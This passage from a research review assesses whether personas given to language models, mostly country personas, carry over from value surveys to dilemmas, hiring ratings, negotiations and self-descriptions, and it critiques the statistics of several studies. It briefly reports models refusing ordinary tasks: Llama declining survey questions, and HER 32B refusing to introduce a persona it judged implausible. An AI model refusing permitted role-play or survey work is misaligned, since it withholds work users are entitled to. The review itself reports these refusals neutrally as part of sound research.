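where R is the number of values that the model rejects in both tasks and M is the number of mismatches. The table gives the alignment rates for seven models, all since replaced by newer ones.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled) | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
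| Canada | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Germany | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| United Kingdom | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| France | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Australia | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| India | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Pakistan | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
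| Philippines | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Egypt | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Uganda | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Most of the models had lower rates with Asian and African personas. Llama averaged 0.49 for the first six countries and 0.38 for the other six, and Claude averaged 0.46 and 0.36. The difference was small for Gemma and GPT-3.5.

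These alignment rates understate the models' consistency. Stated value and chosen action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 combinations of value and context. They agreed in the other 81% to 86%, but the alignment rate is much lower because F1 does not count cases where a model endorses a value in both tasks, and the models endorsed most values.

Suppose two models each give matching answers in both tasks for 85 of 100 values. The first rejects 15 of those 85 and endorses 70, so its F1 score is 30/45, or 0.67. The second rejects 5 and endorses 80, so its score is 10/25, or 0.40. Claude and GPT-4o-mini show the same effect. Claude had slightly fewer mismatches (15.0% against 15.5%), but its average alignment rate was 0.41, compared with 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini.

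A low rate for Uganda might therefore mean that the Ugandan persona contradicted itself more often than the American one, or only that it rejected fewer values. Shen and colleagues report the number of mismatches for each model but not for each country, so we can't tell which.

Flawed items probably account for some of the mismatches too. About 12% of the actions that people checked didn't reflect the intended stance, not far below the mismatch rate of 14% to 19%. But not every flawed action would produce a mismatch, so flawed items are unlikely to explain all of them.

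The mismatches also ran in opposite directions in different models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value in words and then chose the action that supported it. Claude mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing the action against it in 903 of 1,106 mismatches. Either pattern could arise if a model tends to favour one kind of answer in one of the tasks. GPT-3.5, for example, may have favoured whichever action sounded more constructive.

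### Consistency that owes nothing to the country

A model's actions can match its stated values even when the persona has no effect. For example, a model might endorse honesty and choose the honest action whether it is given a German or a Nigerian persona.

This could describe much of GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. With all 12 personas it agreed with most of the values and rejected only a few, such as social power, authority, wealth and obedience. Shen and colleagues didn't also ask the questions without naming a country, so their results can't isolate a persona effect or show whether it transfers. They also had no human answers for comparison, so they couldn't test how accurate the personas were.

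The ranking seems to be better evidence that the country mattered. "Choosing own goals" had GPT-4o-mini's largest gap for the Philippines but one of its smaller gaps for the United States. If naming the country had changed nothing, we would expect similar gaps. However, each country had different action texts, so the Filipino actions may have been harder to match to the value. A cleaner test would be to offer the same two actions to all 12 personas and to the model without a persona.

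### Personas that list their own values

*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026) compares each persona with the same model without one, which Shen and colleagues did not do. It is a bachelor's thesis, submitted at Delft University of Technology in June 2026, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study.

Each of Lakerveld's twelve personas is a list of ten attitudes based on the WVS, such as "very important" for religion and "not very proud" for national pride. None of them names a country. Four personas are moderate, four are at the extremes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and four mix attitudes from opposite ends of its axes. One mixed persona is very religious and highly tolerant, and wants children to learn independence.

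The models answered questions about 616 dilemmas, one for each of Schwartz's 56 values in each of 11 topics. For each dilemma, they first rated their agreement with the value on a six-point scale. They then chose among six actions: a mild, a moderate and a strong one in line with the value, and a mild, a moderate and a strong one against it. Lakerveld asked every question three times with the options shuffled.

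The table gives the average distance, then the alignment rate, which is again an F1 score. Distances range from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Model | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 / 0.646 | 0.493 / 0.603 | 0.657 / 0.658 | 0.691 / 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.642 / 0.727 | 0.424 / 0.719 | 0.520 / 0.784 | 0.579 / 0.741 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.650 / 0.738 | 0.513 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.799 | 0.572 / 0.781 |
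| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.564 / 0.719 | 0.438 / 0.711 | 0.546 / 0.767 | 0.647 / 0.697 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.642 / 0.688 | 0.379 / 0.677 | 0.491 / 0.803 | 0.563 / 0.722 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.629 / 0.719 | 0.400 / 0.705 | 0.531 / 0.784 | 0.590 / 0.736 |

Moderate personas reduced the distance most on every model, for example from 0.642 to 0.379 on Qwen3.6 27B. Mixed personas helped less, and on GPT-OSS 20B they increased the distance.

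The success of the moderate personas may have little to do with values guiding actions. A persona with moderate attitudes tends to answer every question near the middle of the scale, and two such answers are always close together. If Lakerveld's six options are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a model that picked both its stated value and its action at random would have an average distance of 0.78 between them. If it picked at random from only the middle four options, the average distance would be 0.50, lower than for any of the tested models without a persona, even though its actions would be unrelated to its values.

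The alignment rates support this explanation. They fell slightly on all six models with a moderate persona, so there is no sign that values and actions landed on the same side more often. Lakerveld points out that answers near the middle can easily land on opposite sides of the boundary. This is a reasonable defence of the personas, but the shorter distance is then the only evidence in their favour.

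Part of the original gap also came from a difference in strength. Without a persona, the models' most common response to a value was "strongly agree" (35.8% of answers), while their most common action was a mild one that supported it (32.1%). If the options are evenly spaced, those two answers are 0.8 apart even though both support the value. The mild actions were compromises between the value and something that competed with it. People who feel strongly about family traditions may well compromise on how to spend a free afternoon, and most people wouldn't call that inconsistent.

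One way to remove the effect of middling answers is to compare each stated value with an action from an unrelated dilemma:

link = mean distance for unrelated pairs − mean distance for matched pairs

As an invented example, suppose a model without a persona has distances of 0.80 for unrelated pairs and 0.64 for matched ones. The link between values and actions is the difference, 0.16. With a moderate persona, the distances fall to 0.45 and 0.38, and the link falls to 0.07. The persona has reduced both distances but weakened the link.

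Middling answers can't explain the extreme personas' results. These personas raised the alignment rate on all six models, from 0.688 to 0.803 on Qwen3.6 27B, and also reduced the distance. The more likely problem is that a model could take both its stated value and its action directly from the persona's description. One extreme persona, for example, has "egalitarian" views on gender and "high tolerance" of minorities, and Lakerveld asked it how strongly it agreed with "Equality".

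The results for individual values only partly fit this. None of the ten attitudes concerns politeness or forgiveness. The personas did not meaningfully improve results on politeness, but "forgiving" showed one of the clearest gains. Lakerveld accepts that overlapping words may explain some of the improvement.

The choice of prompt may also have exaggerated how much the gap shrank. Lakerveld tried writing the attitudes as ordinary sentences, but kept the list because the gap shrank more with it. When a researcher picks the wording that gives the best result, part of that result is usually luck.

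Even if we accept the gains in full, they show only that a model can apply a list of attitudes in two tasks. With a country persona, the model must also infer the attitudes from the country's name. It might do this when a survey question is directly about religion but fail when someone's religion is one detail in a problem at work.

### Choosing between several values

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and none had a country persona.

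In one post, a separated parent learns that a former partner plans to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house. The four possible responses include insisting on a say in future plans, proposing a meeting and appealing to family traditions. Each response represents one of Schwartz's ten broad values. Huang and colleagues counted how often a model chose responses representing each value and correlated these counts with the model's questionnaire scores for the same values.

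The mean correlation was 0.32. This is weak, though the correlation was only 0.41 for people who took both tests. The estimate is also imprecise, since with ten values an ordinary 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models barely narrows this interval, because the models made nearly identical choices, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair.

That near-perfect agreement may be due to the options themselves. If proposing a meeting is better advice than pulling rank, every model will choose it, regardless of its stated values on power or tradition. The questionnaire doesn't favor one answer in this way, since agreeing with one statement doesn't rule out agreeing with another. The low correlation could then come from the difference between holding a value and giving sensible advice.

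Rewording the questions also changed the models' choices less than their stated values. Across five wordings, questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% of their average and choices by only 2.5%. A model's survey answers can therefore be more sensitive to wording than its decisions, at least when one option is clearly better.

Huang and colleagues used personas in a further experiment, but each persona held a single value and had no nationality. Four models first picked the response that best reflected a given value and were right 88.7% of the time. When they answered as a person who strongly held that value, they picked the matching response less often. Gemini's accuracy fell most, by 3.9% on average.

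The decline is similar to Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that models predict a country's answers better than they role-play people from that country. But it isn't necessarily a failure, because a person who cares deeply about achievement will sometimes put a sick parent first, and a model that role-plays that person well should too.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write their decisions in 36 kinds of situation where two of Schwartz's ten values conflict. GPT-4o scored how far each response reflected a value on a scale from 1 to 6. Zhang and colleagues then compared each value's standing in these conflicts with its standing in the questionnaire that Huang and colleagues also used.

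| Value | Average shift from questionnaire to conflict | Models that shifted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence (care for people close to you) | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism (care for all people and nature) | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret these shifts as a move from broad ideals to practical priorities. The two largest shifts, in tradition and conformity, went in opposite directions even though both values were compared with the same three others (self-direction, stimulation and pleasure). Differences in the strength of the competing values therefore can't explain these two shifts. The particular situations may matter more, since each pair of values was tested in only three situations.

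A model can also shift away from a value and still favor it over most others. Universalism declined, but in the conflicts it still ranked first of the ten values for Qwen3-Max and second for GPT-5.2.

Priorities changed again when the prompt warned that delay would cause "systemic failure" and forbade compromise. Security rose in all ten models, and tradition fell in nine, by 0.54 on average. A country persona that strengthens tradition in a calm dilemma might therefore have less effect in an urgent one. However, a warning about systemic failure is itself a good reason to think about security.

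The personas in this study were people with a stake in the conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over mass surveillance. Compared with a neutral prompt, the assigned side shifted the model's answer in the expected direction for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, and for all ten values on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence that current models can take a side when the prompt specifies one, but a country persona such as "You are from Jordan" does not specify a side on surveillance.

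Models without a persona also favor some cultures' answers in such choices. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers, one written to suit each of ten groups of countries. Every model chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. The answers written for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa were each chosen less than 6% of the time.

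This resembles the surveys, in which GPT-4o without a persona answered almost exactly like Finland. The similarity is only suggestive, because another language model wrote the answers and "Nordic" here means that model's idea of Nordic advice. If the similarity is real, an Egyptian persona has to move the model away from a similar default in both kinds of task.

### A hiring decision

Khan and colleagues, whose survey tests showed how much the order of options matters, also had language models compare cover letters, a task companies already give them. GPT-4o first rewrote each letter, all for technology jobs, in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. With 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, this made 600 pairs. The five models from the survey tests then rated how strongly they preferred one letter of each pair.

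Khan and colleagues varied four features of the request. The model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The rating scale had four, five or six points. The model either gave its reasons before the rating or gave only the rating, and it either compared the two letters or rated each separately. The table shows the size of each effect, with statistically insignificant effects in brackets.

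| Dimension of the letters | Role | Scale | Reasons first | Compared or separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.293 | 0.069 | (0.178) | (0.043) |
| Indulgence | (0.064) | 0.088 | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.367 | 0.067 | 0.770 | (0.053) |
| Masculinity | (0.088) | (0.031) | 0.283 | 0.076 |
| Power distance | (0.106) | 0.046 | (0.015) | (0.025) |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.338 | 0.043 | (0.298) | 0.102 |

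Changing the number of points on the scale affected five of the six dimensions, but only slightly. Changing the role and changing the demand for reasons each affected three dimensions, but more strongly. None of the changes had much effect on preferences about power distance.

The sizes in the last two columns are hard to interpret because of the formula behind them:

effect = |w₁ × μ₁ − w₂ × μ₂|

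Here μ is the average rating under a condition and w is that condition's share of all the ratings. Suppose both conditions average 0.6, but one supplies 70% of the ratings and the other 30%. The formula gives |0.42 − 0.18|, or 0.24, even though the preference hasn't changed. Unequal group sizes could explain why an effect of 0.298 is not significant while one of 0.076 is. The significance tests are more reliable, because they compare each effect with the effects that random shuffling produces in groups of the same size.

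Some of these changes also involve more than wording. Khan and colleagues argue that a hiring manager, an applicant and a career coach should judge a letter alike. But a manager might want evidence that someone will stay for years, while an applicant might prefer the letter that sounds most like them. Asking a model for reasons may also lead it to account for things it would otherwise miss.

None of the roles had a nationality, so the experiment doesn't test whether a country persona transfers, but it does show how large a transferred effect would need to be. If a model playing a Japanese hiring manager preferred collectivist letters more strongly than one playing a hiring manager with no nationality, the difference would have to hold with and without reasons and on every scale. It should also hold when another model rewrites the letters, because GPT-4o's collectivist versions may just be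 better written.

### Negotiations, money and tools

In all of these studies, the model picks or describes an action, and nothing happens as a result. Negotiation comes closer to action because the other side responds. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over 457 divisive topics. The models represented eight countries, including Iraq, Denmark, Thailand and the United States. The researchers trained each model on WVS answers from its country because, in their view, prompts alone often fail to represent a region's values.

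The models bargained over statements of principle, with no money or goods at stake. In each round, a model proposed a new principle and earned points for staying close to its original position, for being acceptable to the other side and for not repeating itself. To measure how much the positions changed, the researchers coded each side's position on Schwartz's ten values before and after. On average, 56% of the codes stayed the same under this procedure, compared with 50% in an ordinary debate. In the ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, the agreed positions also moved towards the American side.

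Negotiation is meant to produce some change, so a change in half the codes isn't a failure. The drift is more worrying for anyone who wants a country persona to last through a long exchange. A persona set only by the prompt might drift further than a trained model, or it might drift less because the instruction stays in the context. These results can't show which is true, because the models had no persona prompt.

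These experiments also don't show what a model with a country persona does when it has money to divide or software to control. Economists' trust game would be a good place to start, because the WVS already includes a question about whether most people can be trusted. One player receives 10 coins and sends some of them to a stranger. The stranger receives triple the number sent and decides how many to return. Lakerveld cites 2025 work by Mannekote and colleagues that compares role-playing models' beliefs with their behaviour in trust simulations.

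Suppose a Danish persona raises a model's survey answer on trust by 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a persona, the model sends 5 of 10 coins, and as a Dane it sends 6.5, an effect of 0.15. The persona effect has transferred to the model's actions, unless the difference is due to chance or the prompt mentions trust. If the model also sends 6.5 coins as a Jordanian, role-play is a more likely cause than nationality.

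An agentic task could test loyalty in a similar way. The model would have to buy office chairs with a purchasing tool, and one supplier, slightly more expensive than the rest, would belong to the manager's cousin. The researcher would run the task with several country personas and with none, and would record the order and every search and message before it. The order is easy to score because the cousin either gets it or doesn't. The earlier steps matter because a persona might affect the first few and then fade as prices and product details fill the conversation.

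## Studies that give one persona several tasks

Tao and colleagues found that naming a country improved GPT-4o's survey answers in most cases, but Ng and Kasneci found no such improvement in its robot decisions. The two studies also used different instructions, languages and values, any of which could explain the different results. A study can avoid this problem by keeping the model and the persona the same and changing only the task.

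The effect of a persona may depend on the task. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes earlier work in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on how models labelled other people's texts.

Kabir and colleagues held the persona fixed while they changed the answer format, and Shen and colleagues held it fixed while they compared stated values with actions. Other researchers have given the same personas tasks that differ more, but most of them measured how varied or repeatable the answers were within each task, not whether they transferred from one task to another. Suppose three personas score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on religion in a survey, and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in their essays. The scores are equally varied in both tasks, but the most religious persona in the survey is the least religious in the essays.

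### Survey questions rewritten as dilemmas

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) come closest to addressing this report's question in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal disputes. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. In each dilemma, one option represents the traditional or survival end of an axis and the other represents the secular or self-expression end.

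They tested 300 of these dilemmas and the original questions on three very small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas came from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, in two versions. The short version says only that the person was born in the country and lives there. The detailed one adds a name and ten attitudes taken from the country's average WVS answers. For example, an Indian persona called Aarav considers God very important and is careful in dealing with people.

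Many answers to the original questions were uninformative about values. Llama refused 10% of the time with the short persona and 30% with the detailed one, even though the detailed persona includes an answer to every question. Dang and colleagues also report that 40% of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Only three of the ten questions have a ten-point scale, so this can't be a share of all its answers on the original scales. It may be a share of its answers to those three questions.

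The answers the models did give clustered in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map. In the dilemmas, all three models moved further in that direction.

### Reading probabilities instead of text

The dilemmas also changed how the researchers read the answer. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Dang and colleagues took the logits for the letters A and B and ignored the rest. If z(pos) is the logit for the secular or self-expression option and z(neg) the logit for the other, then

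P = e^z(pos) / (e^z(pos) + e^z(neg))

With logits of 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. They averaged P over dilemmas and rescaled the average to the original question's scale. On a ten-point scale, 0.73 becomes 1 + 9 × 0.73, or 7.6.

Measuring P can detect differences that reading the printed answers would miss. A model that gives A a 51% probability and B 49% will print "A" if it always chooses the most likely word, and so will a model that gives them 99% and 1%, but their values of P differ greatly. A persona that lowered a model's P from 0.90 to 0.60 would have a measurable effect without changing its printed answer.

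The method also can't record a refusal. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to "I", as the start of "I can't choose", 7% to A and 3% to B. A reader would see a refusal, but P is 0.07 / 0.10, or 0.70. It therefore doesn't show that dilemmas make models more willing to answer.

P measures how confidently a model picks a side, whereas a survey scale measures how strongly someone holds a view. A model with a mild secular leaning might rate itself 6 out of 10 in the survey and still pick the secular side of a dilemma with a probability of 0.95, which converts to a score of 9.6. Dang and colleagues interpret the shift in the dilemmas as a preference that the survey format had hidden, but it could equally be the same mild preference on a scale that exaggerates it. Scoring both the survey questions and the dilemmas in both ways, from probabilities and from text answers, would separate the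 effect of the dilemma from the effect of the scoring.

The dilemmas seem reasonable. Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 checked all 300, and at least two of the three accepted 296. But a realistic dilemma may not measure quite the same thing as the survey question it came from. The dilemmas on happiness, for instance, set happiness against duty, and a happy person may still put duty first. In a separate check on 65 Vietnamese respondents, survey answers were clearly related to dilemma choices for six of the ten questions.

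### What the personas did to the dilemmas

The table gives the distance on the map between each model's position in the dilemmas and the country's real position. It omits Denmark, one of the four countries, because Denmark lies close to where the models already tend to be.

| Persona | Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Gemma | 3.66 | 3.59 | 2.55 |
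| India | Llama | 2.45 | 2.58 | 2.20 |
| India | Qwen | 3.59 | 3.48 | 2.40 |
| Mexico | Gemma | 3.90 | 3.71 | 3.02 |
| Mexico | Llama | 2.65 | 2.80 | 2.76 |
| Mexico | Qwen | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Vietnam | Gemma | 3.05 | 2.95 | 1.18 |
| Vietnam | Llama | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Vietnam | Qwen | 2.97 | 2.78 | 2.87 |

The short persona barely reduced the average distance over these nine combinations, from 3.10 to 3.05. Among all twelve combinations, including the Danish ones, it produced a statistically significant improvement only for Gemma's Danish persona. The detailed persona cut the average to 2.44. Its improvement was significant for Gemma in all four countries and for Qwen's Indian persona, but never for Llama.

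Gemma's results, like Lakerveld's, are evidence that a model can apply attitudes listed in its prompt, but not that it can infer those attitudes from a country's name.

The detailed personas also seem to contain a mistake. All four describe themselves as unhappy, and the Mexican one is "Not at all happy". Denmark regularly ranks among the happiest countries, so the labels for this question were probably reversed. Since happiness counts towards self-expression on the map, the error would have moved the Danish persona away from self-expression.

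Llama's answers may have hardly changed with the persona because the model favours one option letter. Dang and colleagues decided at random which option in each dilemma was A. If a model always favours A, it favours the secular option about half the time, so the average P stays near 0.5 whatever the persona. Such a model would score near the middle of every scale, which could also explain why Llama started closer to all four countries than the other two models did. Presenting every dilemma in both orders would show whether a preference for one letter was responsible. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations, did shift Llama's answers somewhat, but less than the other models'.

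### 1,144 personas in three tasks

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, used far more personas, and tasks that were much less alike. Each persona is a demographic profile in which country is only one of 26 attributes, alongside age, religion, social class, occupation, hobbies and five personality traits. The researchers combined the attributes at random, removed impossible cases such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144 personas.

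Each persona filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral disputes on a five-point scale, and introduced itself three times in its own words. The eight models were mostly open-weight and came from the Llama, Qwen and MiniMax families. Four had extra training for role-play. None was a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

For the two rating tasks, one measure of variety was how many answer options the personas effectively used. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of personas choosing each option on an item, then

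E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

E is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 5 if their answers are spread evenly over all five options. On the personality questionnaire, 83.7% of the answers from CoSER-Llama, a model trained on characters from novels, were 3s, and the rest were 1s and 5s. If a single item had this share of 3s and equal numbers of 1s and 5s, its E would be 1.40.

The researchers also had personality answers from 2,058 Americans. They drew a sphere around each person's set of answers, wide enough to include a fixed number of people with similar answers. Coverage, the share of spheres that contained at least one persona, ranged from 6% for MiniMax-M2-Her to 80% for Qwen3 4B. The researchers had no human answers for the other two tasks.

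Xiao and colleagues measured features of the self-introductions, such as length, hedging and emotional words, because these texts have no answer options to count. They computed how much of the variation in these features came from differences between personas rather than among the three texts by the same persona. A share of 0.5 means that half of the variation comes from differences between personas.

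| Model | Options used, personality | Options used, moral disputes | Share due to persona, self-introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.36 | 2.99 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.98 | 1.20 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.02 | 2.01 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.23 | 1.83 | 0.34 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B | 1.36 | 4.27 | 0.28 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B | 2.35 | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| HER 32B | 3.58 | 3.21 | 0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 2.86 | 0.17 |

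People used 3.69 options on the personality items. CoSER-Llama had the least variety of any model on those items but the most in the moral disputes. Qwen3 4B gave nearly uniform moral judgments, and all 1,144 personas chose the same answer on 17 of the 131 disputes. However, its self-introductions depended most on the persona.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that variety in one task is a weak predictor of variety in another. The rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.14 across all eight models, but it rises to 0.71 without CoSER-Llama. With so few models and a result that depends so heavily on one of them, these data can neither establish a correlation nor rule one out.

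### Variety without a persona effect

A large spread of answers need not come from the personas. A model that picked its moral judgments at random would use all five options and give more varied answers than any of the eight models. To test whether the spread was related to the persona, Xiao and colleagues calculated how much of it a persona's politics explained. Politics explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the spread, depending on the model.

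That is close to zero. With four political categories and 1,144 personas, random answers would give an average of 3/1,143, or 0.26%. Gender, country and social class also explained little, so CoSER-Llama's variety in the moral disputes may be mostly noise. The last column of the table is consistent with this, because the models with more varied moral judgments tended to have self-introductions that depended less on the persona (a rank correlation of −0.57, again from only eight models).

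The wording of the moral task probably contributed. The prompt had the model speak from the persona's perspective, then described it as an "impartial, third-person observer" of the dispute. That description could reasonably be read as an instruction to leave the persona's politics and nationality aside.

The personality questionnaire gave the opposite result. For seven of the eight models, personas with a higher level of a trait in their profiles also tended to score higher on it in their answers, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.94. This task is easier because the profile specifies whether the persona is high or low in extraversion.

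The gaps between "high" and "low" personas were also very wide, from 4.1 to 13.7 standard deviations for those seven models. Xiao and colleagues call anything above 2 huge by the standards of personality research, but those standards come mostly from comparing groups that were not selected for the trait, such as men and women. On a normally distributed trait, the gap between the top third of people and the bottom third would be about 4.1. By that fairer comparison, only five of the seven models exaggerated the gap.

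The self-introductions mentioned the persona's country 86% of the time, compared with 30% for age and 23% for social class. But country hardly affected the moral judgments produced with the same profiles. As with the stories in Bhatt and Diaz's study, national details were a poor predictor of values.

Free text also produced refusals that might not have shown up on a rating scale. HER 32B refused to introduce one persona. The stated reasons were that an accountant with no education was contradictory and that someone so neurotic and disagreeable was unlikely to have a stable career in accounting.

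### Essays, posts and conversations

*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) compares personas in questionnaires and chats, which is the most practical comparison if people mostly meet personas in conversation. It tested five open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The personas had a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political position, but no country. Each persona answered questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and replied to open questions, such as what music it likes. In some chats, a second model responded and the persona replied again.

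GPT-4o labelled the texts, for example as left or right, and the researchers measured how mixed the labels were. If P(x) is the share of texts with label x, and there are n possible labels, then

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

The entropy is 0 when every text gets the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. A text with no clear label counted as half one label and half the other. If four of a left-wing persona's ten replies sound left-wing and the other six contain no politics, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy is 0.88. A persona that sounds left-wing in seven replies and right-wing in three also gets 0.88, so the measure can't distinguish leaving politics out from expressing contradictory views.

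Reusens and colleagues found the most consistent results in questionnaires, essays and posts. In chats, a persona's assigned traits were not significantly more consistent than its unassigned ones. Consistency scores in different tasks were mostly weakly correlated, so a persona that was consistent in a questionnaire was not necessarily consistent in a chat.

Much of this is because the personas often didn't express their views. Political views rarely came up when someone asked about music, as they rarely would with a person. Personas were slightly more consistent when a longer chat included a second reply, probably because it gave them another chance to reveal something. Country personas would have the same problem, since a request for help with a spreadsheet gives a devout Jordanian and a secular Dane little to disagree about.

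Low entropy can also come from a model's usual tone. Llama 3.3 70B's entropy on happiness was 0.05 when the persona specified only an occupation and 0.07 when it specified a mood. The model sounds cheerful by default, and uniformly cheerful answers count as consistent even when the persona isn't specified as happy.

### 93,312 lists of values

Greco and colleagues report the most favourable results. They defined ten attitudes, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, each with two to four levels, and used all 93,312 possible combinations. For each combination, gpt-oss-20B wrote a profile of a few hundred words and chose a plausible country. It made 17.5% of the personas American and 8.7% Polish. The model therefore guessed the country from the values, which is the reverse of what a model must do when given a country persona.

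The same personas then completed three tasks. On the ten map questions, their positions were spread much more widely than those of real countries, as individuals' positions should be. Personas with extreme attitudes generally fell near the edges of the map. This is a weak test, because the profile already covers nearly all the topics in the ten questions.

For the second task, the personas answered 36 other WVS questions. Greco and colleagues grouped the personas by continent, by town or country, and by education, and compared each group's answers with those of real people in the same group. The average score was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. They give no score for the model without a persona, so it's hard to say how good this is. The personas also cover every combination of attitudes about equally, so any large group of them will contain a broad mix of opinions, which can match a divided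 population fairly well even if no single persona resembles anyone in it.

The moral questionnaire is more informative, because the profiles don't state the answers. Average loyalty scores rose from 2.77 out of 5 for personas that were not proud of their country to 4.61 for very proud ones. Average purity scores rose from 2.55 for personas that considered religion unimportant to 4.09 for those that considered it quite important. Average scores for care for others stayed above 4 at every level of the attitudes that best predicted them. The persona's attitudes evidently affected related moral concerns more than unrelated ones. The links from pride to loyalty and from religion to purity appeared again when the researchers repeated the work with Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

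Nobody checked these links against people, though. Greco and colleagues compared them with scores that Gemini 3 Pro had given each attitude. They chose Gemini because the other models they tried mostly gave neutral scores. Anthropologists reviewed the scores, but agreement between two models may still reflect a stereotype that both have learned.

In all three tasks, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, usually ratings. The results are evidence that a persona can be coherent across questionnaires, but they do not show what it would write or do. The model also answered all 36 moral items in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

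Even among questionnaires, the choice of model mattered a lot. The same list of attitudes produced positions on the map that were 1.4 to 1.8 units apart on average, depending on which two models are compared. Some of that distance is random variation, which the researchers didn't measure separately.

The map test would be more demanding if the researchers deleted the passage on religion from each profile and then asked about God. The model would have to infer the answer from the persona's views on abortion, obedience and national pride, which it could do only if it had learned how values go together. The researchers could then check its answer against those of WVS respondents with the same views.

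### How far the personas carried over

| Study | Held fixed | What varied | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Three small models; short and detailed personas for four countries | Survey questions or two-option dilemmas, and how the answer was read | Attitudes stated in the detailed persona affected Gemma's choices in all four countries; the short persona had almost no effect on the dilemmas |
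| Xiao and colleagues | Eight models; 1,144 demographic profiles | Personality ratings, moral ratings, self-introductions | Stated traits appeared in the personality ratings and country in the introductions; politics and country hardly affected moral ratings |
| Reusens and colleagues | Five models; personas with a mood, job, personality or political position | Questionnaires, essays, posts, chats | Assigned traits were fairly consistent in the first three, with no significant advantage over unassigned traits in chats |
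| Greco and colleagues | Three models; 93,312 lists of attitudes | Map questions, other WVS questions, a moral questionnaire | Pride carried over to loyalty and religiosity to purity, all within questionnaires |

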